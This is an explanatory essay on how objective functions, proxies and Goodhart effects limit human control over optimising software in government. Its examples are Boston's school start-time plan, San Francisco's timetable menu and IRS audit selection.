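# Limits of human control over optimising systems in public administration

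## What optimising systems are and what it means to control them

An optimising system is software that searches among possible decisions for those that score best on a stated measure, within stated limits. Governments use such software to choose which benefit claims to investigate and to draw up timetables, and since 2025 some agencies have begun handing whole tasks to AI agents. Officials choose the software's goals, but few of them, and few of the citizens affected, ever read the formulas and code that turn those goals into decisions. It can therefore be hard to tell who, if anyone, is in control.

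### The parts of an optimising system

Suppose a city has ten food inspectors to share between two districts, North and South. The possible *decisions* are the eleven ways of splitting them, from ten in North and none in South to the reverse. To compare the splits the city needs an *objective function*, the formula that gives each possible decision a score, which the system then makes as high (or as low) as it can. Let the score be the number of hygiene violations that inspectors find in a month. In North the first inspector finds 20, and each further inspector finds two fewer than the one before, because inspectors go to the worst kitchens first. In South the first finds 13 and each further one finds one fewer. With n inspectors in North and m in South, the problem is:

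maximise 21n − n² + 14m − m(m + 1)/2

subject to n + m = 10, with n and m whole numbers no smaller than zero.

The second line holds the *constraints*. A constraint is a condition that a decision must meet whatever its score, such as a budget or a legal limit. The remaining part is the *search method*, the procedure for finding the best decision. Here it can be as crude as scoring all eleven splits. These are six of them:

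| Inspectors in North / South | Violations found | Score if each South violation counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 8 / 2 | 129 | 179 |
| 6 / 4 | **136** | 228 |
| 5 / 5 | 135 | 245 |
| 2 / 8 | 114 | **266** |
| 0 / 10 | 85 | 255 |

The best split is six and four. If a law required at least five inspectors in South, the best lawful split would be five and five, and the city would find only one fewer violation a month. The last column matters more. The city wants to keep people from falling ill, and it uses violations as a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the real aim. If South has the hospital kitchens, and the city decides that a violation there should count three times, the best split becomes two and eight. The search works correctly in both cases, but the change in the formula moves four inspectors to South.

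Constraints can go wrong too, usually because someone left one out. *George Dantzig*, an interview by Irv Lustig, records how the American mathematician used a computer in the 1950s to work out a diet for losing weight. The first optimal diet included a couple of gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next day's optimum included 200 bouillon cubes. He limited the cubes to two a day and then added limits on other foods, until his wife Anne lost patience and devised a diet herself. The original constraints didn't rule out gallons of vinegar because nobody had thought they needed to. The mistake did no harm because someone checked the diet before anyone followed it.

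Larger problems need a search method that doesn't check every option. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70! ways to do it (70 × 69 × 68 and so on down to 1), which is more than 10 to the power of 100. An Earth packed with computers, each checking a billion assignments a second since the big bang, would not have finished. The simplex method, which Dantzig proposed in 1947, found the best assignment in about a second on a large computer of the 1970s. An official who receives such an answer therefore cannot check it by going through the alternatives. The official can check the formula and the limits and judge whether the result seems sensible, but otherwise has to rely on the mathematics.

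### Four kinds of system in government

Much of the software that makes decisions about citizens is *fixed-rule automation*, which applies a written rule to the facts of a case and does not optimise anything. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands has handled ordinary speeding offences since 1990: a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central agency's computers generate and send the fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is the same whatever the circumstances. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year.

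Rule-following software computes one answer per case, without comparing alternatives or trying to raise a score. Its failures are still relevant to control, because people have to turn the law into code and then find and correct the errors. In the child benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues report, even IT specialists could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Staff who withdrew a wrong decision sometimes could not delete it from the data and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. If officials struggle to inspect and correct this software, adding a search over alternatives is unlikely to make that easier.

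A *risk score* is a model's estimate of how likely a case is to have some property, such as an error in a benefit claim. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the examples of judges who consult such scores when deciding on pretrial release and child services workers who consult them when choosing which families to investigate. A score determines a decision only when an agency attaches a rule to it, such as a cut-off above which everyone is investigated, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check for welfare applications. Optimisation typically happens at two stages. Analysts first fit the model by minimising its prediction errors on past cases. Then, if the office has time for 500 investigations and takes the 500 highest scores, it is choosing the set of cases expected to contain the most incorrect claims, provided the estimates are sound.

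*Mathematical optimisers* solve larger versions of the inspector problem. They use an explicit formula and explicit constraints, and search through more combinations than anyone could list. Boston used one to plan new school start times. They suit some tasks better than others. The political economist Abby Innes writes that Soviet attempts at mathematical planning in the 1960s made headway with production inside single enterprises and with some transport problems, but stalled wherever they met change and uncertainty. Innes was writing a polemic against a British government's reform plans, and the Soviet economy had plenty of other troubles, but the pattern is consistent with the mathematics, because a model can only compare the options and effects that its builders have put into it.

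The fourth kind consists of *systems that learn or act as agents*. A learning system uses past results to adjust how it scores. An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and other software. The United Arab Emirates has a programme to bring such agents into government work. With this fourth kind, officials write down the goal and some limits, but not the steps.

Real agencies mix these kinds of system. In the Dutch tax office, fixed rules settled most returns, while fraud-risk rules selected the rest for an official to review. The office had announced that data analysis would eventually replace the fraud-risk rules.

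### From ground rules to objective functions

The habit of scoring government decisions by formula grew out of the Second World War. An official Royal Air Force history dates the formation of the force's research section at Stanmore, an early home of what became known as operational research, to August and September 1939. The physicist Philip Morse and the chemist George Kimball, who worked for the United States Navy, later set out the field's methods in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). They write that the analyst supplies "a quantitative basis for decisions" and insist that the analyst should not make the decision. The executive's job is to take account of politics, morale and tradition, which often matter and can't be expressed in numbers.

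They also held that choosing the measure is often the decisive step, and their best example is a proxy that nearly led to the wrong answer. Early in the war, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean to protect them. The guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and they seemed a waste when judged by planes shot down, since the crews brought down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks. The analysts instead compared the losses of ships that fired with those of ships that did not. Naval Gazing's *Operations Research in the Atlantic* (2018) reports that firing back at level bombers cut the chance of being sunk from 25% to 10%. The gunfire was spoiling the pilots' aim. By Morse and Kimball's reckoning, the guns more than justified their expense if they cut the chance of sinking by over half, which they did. The analysts were comparing records, not running an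 experiment, so ships that fired may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison settled an argument that had gone on for nearly a year.

In 1946, as mathematical adviser to the comptroller of the US Air Force, Dantzig set out to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. The first model described which activities used up which resources, but it had no objective function. An astronomical number of plans satisfied it. Planners chose among them using ground rules from those in authority. A big plan had hundreds of these rules, and Dantzig gave Lustig a typical one: "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to replace the rules with an explicit formula to maximise or minimise.

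Linear programming ("programming" was the military word for planning) was new in joining a stated objective to a search method good enough to find the best plan. Dantzig told Lustig that the whole idea of an objective function was unknown before then, but that goes too far. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Dantzig, cautions against crediting him with the concept, and the analysts who compared sinkings were already scoring decisions.

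Dantzig had a good argument that stating an explicit objective would strengthen the people in charge. Without a stated goal, Dantzig wrote, planners confuse means with ends. Asked how to win the war, a Navy man will answer battleships and an Air Force general will answer bombers. An explicit objective exposes this confusion and lets others challenge the goal. But generals who approve a formula at the start have to foresee absurdities that they would have had many chances to notice if they had answered questions throughout the planning. Formulas also tend to leave out whatever nobody can count, which is the writer Phil Tinline's main complaint in *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter.

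### The three capacities of control

In a lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the problem of foreseeing what learning machines will do. Draughts programs of the time adjusted the weights they gave to pieces and positions by going back over past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand any such machine, but he argued that it may finish its task long before anyone works out how it operates, when criticism is no longer useful.

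Wiener compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles may be perfectly good but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient still falls over. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. A more everyday example is a bottle factory instructed to produce as much as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

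Controlling an optimising system requires three separate capacities: setting its aim, seeing what it does, and changing or stopping it. The factory owner could set the aim, but set it badly. The owner could also stop the machines at any time, but could not see the stock soon enough.

The capacities can partly substitute for one another. Wiener warned that people who cannot intervene once a machine has started must make sure beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". Dantzig could start with a hopeless specification of a diet because he could see each menu before anyone ate it and easily correct the program. An agency that sends out a million letters overnight cannot check each one and correct the program before they go out.

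### Who holds them

Officials and citizens differ in how far they can set a system's aim, see its results and intervene, and officials also differ among themselves. A legislature sets the aim in law, but a designer or contractor writes the version that the computer runs. Agency staff may see error rates and patterns in outcomes, while a citizen usually sees one letter about one case. A minister can order a system switched off, whereas a citizen can object to a single decision, go to court or vote, which are slower and less precise ways to intervene.

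Officials can also hold a power on paper without being able to use it, as the history of the Dutch student grants office shows. According to Bovens and Zouridis, until the 1960s its officials had enormous discretion in judging each case and did not always use it well. Girls could receive less than boys because they could sew their own clothes, and a head of department refused a grant to a student who arrived by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step required staff to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law confirmed the change, and form processors replaced the officials.

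Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved from "street-level" officials, who meet the public, to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. When designers translated the student travel-expense rules into code, they chose one reading of the law for every student, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. They propose remedies for all three capacities: parliamentary review of how a law will become software, publication of the decision trees, and hardship clauses that let a person step in when the rule produces an unjust result.

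Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies that process routine cases in bulk, and they make no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. But a later study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that front-line staff kept some hidden room for interpretation. Officials who enter the data can still adjust it to get the outcome they think is right. This softens some bad decisions, but managers looking at the system's records do not see how their staff reach decisions.

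The law still requires ministers and senior managers to approve each new application or link between databases. Yet at the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, a small group of developers, housed separately from the main operation, devises changes to the software and proposes them to management. The group has no formal authority to make decisions, but Zouridis and colleagues conclude that it steers much of the software's development. They also write that nobody had yet systematically studied whether democratic checks on such developers had grown stronger since 2002.

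## Turning policy aims into something a computer can maximise

The Dutch developers had a written law to turn into code, but a school district that wants healthy, affordable and fair school hours starts with only those broad aims. Someone has to turn them into a number before an optimiser can use them.

### From several aims to one score

Officials usually list the criteria they care about, choose a measure for each one, put the measures on a common scale, such as 0 to 100, and give each criterion a weight. The computer then multiplies each measure by its weight, adds up the results and searches for the plan with the highest total.

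Suppose a school district is comparing two timetables and cares about teenagers' sleep, money and the stability of family routines. It measures sleep by the percentage of high school students who start at 8 a.m. or later. Savings of $10 million a year earn 100 points, and smaller savings earn proportionally fewer. It measures stability by the percentage of families whose start time moves by less than half an hour.

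| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 90 | 60 |
| Savings | 80 | 50 |
| Stability | 20 | 70 |
| Total if the weights are 40%, 30% and 30% | **66** | 60 |
| Total if the weights are 30%, 30% and 40% | 59 | **61** |

Moving a tenth of the weight from sleep to stability reverses the result. Plan A is 30 points ahead on both sleep and savings and 50 points behind on stability, so it wins whenever stability has less than 37.5% of the weight. A computer can calculate that threshold, but the district can't use the data alone to decide which side of it to choose. That depends on how many disrupted mornings a later start for teenagers is worth, which is a political question even when an analyst settles it by entering a weight of 0.3.

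The choice of measure can matter as much as the weights, and it's easier to miss. Suppose the district keeps the second set of weights but counts only a change of an hour or more as disruption. If half of families avoid such a change under Plan A and 80% avoid it under Plan B, Plan A again scores higher, by 71 to 65.

Some comparisons don't need weights. A Plan C that scored 55, 50 and 65 would match Plan B on one criterion and do worse on the other two, so the district could reject it. The plans left after all such comparisons are *efficient*, meaning that no other plan does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Officials can choose among the efficient plans without setting weights first.

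A menu can also contain compromises that no set of weights would select. Suppose Plan D scores 74, 64 and 42. It lies between A and B on all three criteria, and a divided district might happily settle on it. But each of its scores falls just short of the halfway point between A and B (75, 65 and 45), so either A or B gets a higher total whatever the weights.

### Boston redraws the school day

Boston Public Schools was spending more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport when it launched a national competition for better bus routes in the winter of 2016. Like many American districts, it staggers its start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Ten people spent more than 3,000 hours planning the routes, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019). (INFORMS is an association for operations research.)

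A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's routing algorithm, which assigns each student to a stop within walking distance and links the stops into trips. For each school it keeps several possible sets of trips, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can go on to serve other schools. Keeping just two options per school and choosing between them for the whole city at once improved the results by 20% over taking the best option for each school separately.

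The algorithm's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual solution. To be cautious, the district removed only 50 buses in 2017. That saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Few people object to paying less for the same ride, and Boston kept the routes.

Start times were much harder. A 1990 policy put schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and required the groups to rotate every five years, but nobody enforced the rotation. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., although research links early starts to poor sleep and worse health in teenagers. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

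Changing school start times changes which buses can serve which schools, so the MIT team had to model start times and buses together. For every pair of schools and every pair of possible start times, they calculated how easily one bus could serve both schools at those times. This gave a proxy for transport costs quick enough to use in a search. The search picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while the others stay fixed, and repeats this with new schools until it finds no more improvements. If the only aim had been to use fewer buses, Boston could have managed with 450.

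It wasn't the only aim. From 2016 the district consulted residents about their values, and Bertsimas and colleagues list the main objectives that came out:

- as many high school students as possible starting after 8 a.m.
- as few elementary students as possible finishing after 4 p.m.
- priority for schools with many special-education students
- transport savings to spend in classrooms

The district wanted to achieve all of these objectives equitably. The team combined them in a weighted average and explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The plan the district chose would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the further savings ranged from $12 million to $18 million a year.

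In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously adopted a policy of optimising future start times for these criteria. The timetable families then saw changed the start times of 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Law professor Ellen Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), describes the reaction. Some elementary schools were to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and some parents faced as many as three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote.

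### What the formula left out

None of the four objectives penalised changing a school's start time, so moving a school by two hours counted no worse than leaving it unchanged. That probably explains much of the 85%. Headline figures such as the percentage of students who start before 8 a.m. don't reveal the problem either, because they don't measure the effect on a parent with children at three schools.

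The district had consulted about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But according to Goodman, the consultation didn't make clear how the new times would affect particular students, and families had no chance to try out the model. They were discussing aims, and they could easily support more sleep for teenagers without realising that it meant a 7:15 start for a six-year-old.

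Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, argued that people who understood what the algorithm was balancing would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. Some of them might have, but misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the opposition. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also opposed the plan, even though it spread the most desirable start times almost equally across racial groups. The NAACP objected that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust. The formula didn't count that hardship, and a better explanation of the formula wouldn't have removed it.

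Did Boston lose control of its optimiser? It seems to me a mistake to read the episode that way.

The search had done what officials asked, as The Boston Globe opinion piece *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) argues. The district set its aims badly but, unlike Wiener's factory owner, found out in time. It saw the consequences when it published the timetable, and stopped before any child's school day had changed.

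Stopping the plan was a blunt form of control, though, and some residents had more of it than others. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the protest came from wealthier parts of the city. Schools with more disadvantaged students had also sent back fewer replies to the district's survey on start times. When the district withdrew the plan instead of revising it, the old timetable stayed, along with its early starts for most teenagers. Goodman suggests that the team could have run the search again with more weight on stability, accepting somewhat less equity. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise write that the families' concerns could become new objectives.

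### San Francisco asks for a menu

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston team, for help. A California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They looked for schedules that were "good enough" and narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add their own constraints and see the best schedules that remained.

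The officials could also see how much each option would disrupt existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). By April 2021 they had chosen three start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30) for all 133 schools, and the new schedule saves nearly $5.5 million a year.

Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, present this as a general method. Officials know the aims and local conditions but can't solve the mathematical problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the policy context. The work slows down if each has to wait for the other after every change. Delarue, Lian and Martin conclude that an interactive tool officials can use alone is a better investment than a faster algorithm.

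The plan survived, but San Francisco had two advantages that Boston lacked. The law gave it little choice but to change, and the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines by moving classes online. The evidence on satisfaction is also fairly modest. INFORMS reports majority approval in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. *Surprise?* (2023), a research poster on the results, gives an average of 3.26 out of 5 from 5,773 ratings (another 531 responses had no rating). If both describe the same survey, most of the people the district asked did not reply. Average satisfaction was below the neutral score of 3 among African American respondents (2.98) and American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents (2.90).

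Administrators also need to be able to adjust a plan after it goes live. The school district in Columbus, Ohio, began running bus routes from a vendor called AlphaRoute in autumn 2022, under a three-year contract worth $1.6 million. Fortune (2023) reports that the district couldn't make changes quickly enough with the software and went back to its old system midway through the school year.

### Which tax errors count

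Unlike a new school timetable, which reaches everyone at once and in public, tax audits arrive one letter at a time. The objective behind them can therefore affect people for years before anyone sees the pattern.

The Earned Income Tax Credit supports low- and middle-income workers in the United States, and pays them the difference when the credit is larger than the tax they owe. Around 40% or more of the individual audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have focused on returns that claim it. This high share goes back to a political bargain in 1997, when the Clinton administration accepted heavier enforcement to preserve the credit's funding.

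Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014 in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024, first circulated in 2023). The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the racial gap in two ways. A check against North Carolina voter records suggested that one method tends to understate the gap and the other to overstate it. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though its selection process was blind to race.

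To find out why, they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which reveal errors on returns that the IRS would normally never have checked. Among the returns claiming the credit, they trained one model to predict how much people had overclaimed in refundable credits, and another to predict all the tax they had underreported. Each model then selected 1.45% of claimants, the same share that the IRS really audited. These are the results by the calculation that tends to understate the racial gap:

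| Basis for selection | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses when the objective changes. Overclaimed credits can't exceed the maximum credit, but the tax someone can avoid by hiding business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hide the most income are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often list a child who doesn't meet the rules (27% of returns, against 16%). The researchers suggest that family structure is one reason, since people can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child.

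Elzayn and colleagues tested a version of the choice between finding as many incorrect returns as possible and recovering as much money as possible. They compared models that predict whether a return overclaims credits by a set amount with models that predict how many dollars it overclaims, and found no evidence that this choice drives the gap. The gap depended instead on which money the models were designed to find.

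The real selection formula is confidential, so the study relies on simulation. Still, the model for overclaimed credits comes close to the actual audit rates, and official documents describe the main selection program as a search for ineligible credit claims. The objective explains only part of the gap, because even perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed would narrow it only to 2.31% against 1.23%. Prediction errors seem to account for some of the rest.

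Counting incorrect returns causes a different problem. The IRS judges its selection system mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue, which it tries to keep low. GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, notes that when taxpayers don't answer the audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim and records a change, so an unanswered letter counts as a successful audit. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who made mistakes, which would be a Goodhart effect. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

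The narrower objective has a practical advantage. An audit of a return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other returns that claim the credit. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that aiming at total underreported tax would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but examiners with the right training are scarce, so in the short term the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits.

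### How the tax authority responded

The IRS accepted the general findings. In *Prepared Remarks* (Werfel, 2023), delivered that September, its commissioner promised fewer postal audits of people claiming refundable credits, an updated risk score and two trials of new selection methods. One trial uses machine learning to look for all kinds of errors in credit claims, and the other concentrates on business expenses. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, shows that the IRS acted on its promise to cut audits. The division responsible started 183,607 audits of the earned income tax credit in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%.

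As of May 2025 the IRS had no results on whether the racial gap had narrowed, and no measurable target for narrowing it. Managers told TIGTA that their goal was to select taxpayers solely by their risk of noncompliance. That goal gives little guidance on the gap, because both models in the study select taxpayers this way and reach opposite results. The agency agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

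There is still a case for checking credits. The share of refundable credit payments that were improper rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. These figures don't show that the fall in audits caused the rise, but they make it harder to defend simply auditing fewer claimants. The IRS also has fewer people to do the costlier work. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, found in September that audits still fell mostly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

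### Aims that resist a common scale

The case for using an optimiser is strong when the existing policy is inefficient. In Boston, the MIT team found that the district could reduce both early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children with few or no extra buses. No set of weights on those criteria would have justified the old timetable, so it wasn't a careful compromise between them. The team's curve of cost against community satisfaction also let the district put numbers on any of these trade-offs for the first time. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, made a similar point in The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), saying that exposing the disparities was worthwhile even though the plan failed.

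An agency that refuses to write down weights still applies them. Boston's old timetable favoured wealthier neighbourhoods, but nobody had to defend a formula that did so. The IRS had in practice given more weight to overclaimed credits than to hidden income, and outside researchers had to work out how this affected Black taxpayers.

But writing a formula requires more agreement than people may have. In the Boston survey, parents and staff disagreed about start times even within a single school, and each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. People's aims also change when they see a concrete plan. Many Boston families discovered how much they valued stability only when they read the new timetable, although Bertsimas and colleagues call the city's criteria "an objective standard agreed upon by the community".

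Anyone who uses a weighted total also assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. In the example of Plans A and B, the first set of weights makes one percentage point of stability worth $100,000 in savings. Some parents would say that no amount of savings justifies sending a small child out before dawn. The district could meet their objection with a constraint, such as a rule that no elementary school may start before 7:30, but someone would still have to choose 7:30 over 7:15 or 7:45, and the choice would affect the cost.

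A menu of plans lets officials put off choosing the weights, but they still have to choose the criteria first. If nobody has thought to measure disruption, a thousand efficient plans may all be disruptive, and the officials comparing them won't know. San Francisco's approach was better suited here because officials could look at a schedule, notice something they disliked, add a constraint and see new options within a minute or so.

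## What happens when a stand-in measure is optimised hard

San Francisco's officials could reject a schedule that looked wrong, but a computer had chosen the schedules they saw by searching for high scores on imperfect measures. Such a search can weaken the link between a measure and the aim it stands in for, even if the measure was good beforehand and nobody cheats.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, because a pattern can weaken a great deal and still be more useful to rely on than to ignore.

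Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- *regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors
- *extremal*: the search reaches extreme cases where past experience no longer applies
- *causal*: acting on the measure breaks its connection with the aim
- *adversarial*: people or organisations with other aims exploit the measure

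Only the adversarial kind needs someone with other aims. The rest can happen in an agency where everybody is honest.

### Picking the lucky errors

Suppose a city wants to fund one job-training proposal. Each proposal has a true value, which nobody can observe, and a score, which equals the true value plus an error. The true values follow a bell curve around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points (so about two-thirds of proposals lie within 10 points of the average). The errors follow an identical bell curve and have nothing to do with the true values. For a proposal with a given score:

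expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 100, so the expected true value is half the score. A proposal that scores 40 is worth 20 on average, because a high score is as likely to come from luck as from merit. If the city picks the highest score, it can expect these results:

| Proposals compared | Winning score | True value of the winner | Disappointment |
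|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

The wider search gives the city better results, but they fall further short of expectations. An official who knew only that a programme was expected to deliver 54 points and delivered 27 might scrap the search, even though it was finding much better proposals than a narrower search would have.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007. They recommend moving each estimate towards the average, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

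This adjustment lowers the city's expectations, but it can change the winner only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose proposal A extends a familiar scheme and scores 40, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. Proposal B is new and scores 60, but its errors have a standard deviation of 20. By the formula above, A is worth 32 on average and B only 12.

Without the adjustment, a search tends to favour the options that analysts understand least. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value are typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. The adjustment prevents this only if the analysts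 know how unreliable their estimates are. The article notes that if they have misjudged this for some options, a wide search is likely to find those options.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the city's table, the true value keeps rising as the search widens, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a winning score almost always reflects some merit as well as luck. If the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, the probability of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases, so a single enormous error can decide the result.

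Suppose the city now measures every proposal perfectly, except that one in a thousand contains a clerical error that adds between 100 and 100,000 points. Among 100 proposals, there is a 90% chance of no error, and the winner's true value averages about 23. Among 10,000 proposals, there will be about ten errors, and the proposal with the largest one wins. Its true value averages roughly zero, the same as for a proposal picked at random, so the city has lost the entire gain by comparing a hundred times as many proposals.

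*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version, which describes how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to what it would be with no selection. If the errors are independent and their probability falls faster than exponentially with their size, and the true values have no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

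An agency that selects options by an imperfect score can get worse results by being too selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a case where true values lie between 0 and 1 and the score's errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options rises at first and then drops sharply. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between score and true value. That share is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

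The IRS audited 1.45% of the people claiming the tax credit, and no realistic risk score would meet the rule's standard. But the rule is too pessimistic for general use. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power-law tail as well, selection became harmful only at about the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256. Selection caused hardly any problem when the errors followed a bell curve.

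An agency therefore needs to know something about its largest errors, but there is little evidence about them. Kwa and colleagues tested two programs that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Sums of money are less reassuring, since incomes and debts often include a few enormous values. An agency can protect itself by ranking cases on a bounded number, such as the probability that a claim is wrong, but this ranking ignores how much money is at stake. The city could also have someone check every score above 60, because true values that high almost never occur.

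These results also mostly assume that errors are independent of true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which the worst options have the most heavy-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit, even though errors average zero for options of every quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also finds that the relationship between error and true value matters, as well as the tail of the error distribution. This is a realistic worry for the city, because a team that hasn't thought about what could go wrong may write a proposal that is both worse and more overrated.

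### Beyond the range of experience

Systematic errors can also mislead an optimiser. A benefits office, for example, might have one interviewer, with interviews lasting ten minutes on average and claimants arriving at random times. In the office's records, waits averaged 10, 15 and 23 minutes when the interviewer was busy 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A straight line through these figures predicts a wait of about 41 minutes at 98%. If managers ask a scheduling program to keep the interviewer as busy as possible without the predicted wait exceeding 45 minutes, it will accept 98%.

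The simplest queueing formula gives a very different answer. If the interviewer is busy a share u of the time, the average wait is:

10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

At 98% that comes to 490 minutes, or more than eight hours. The office would close before waits got that long, but the schedule would clearly be unworkable.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The same formula holds throughout, but the office had seen only the part of the curve that looks almost straight. In other cases the relationship itself changes at the extreme, which they call a *change in regime*. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their range, so the link between the reading and the damage is different in the worst storms.

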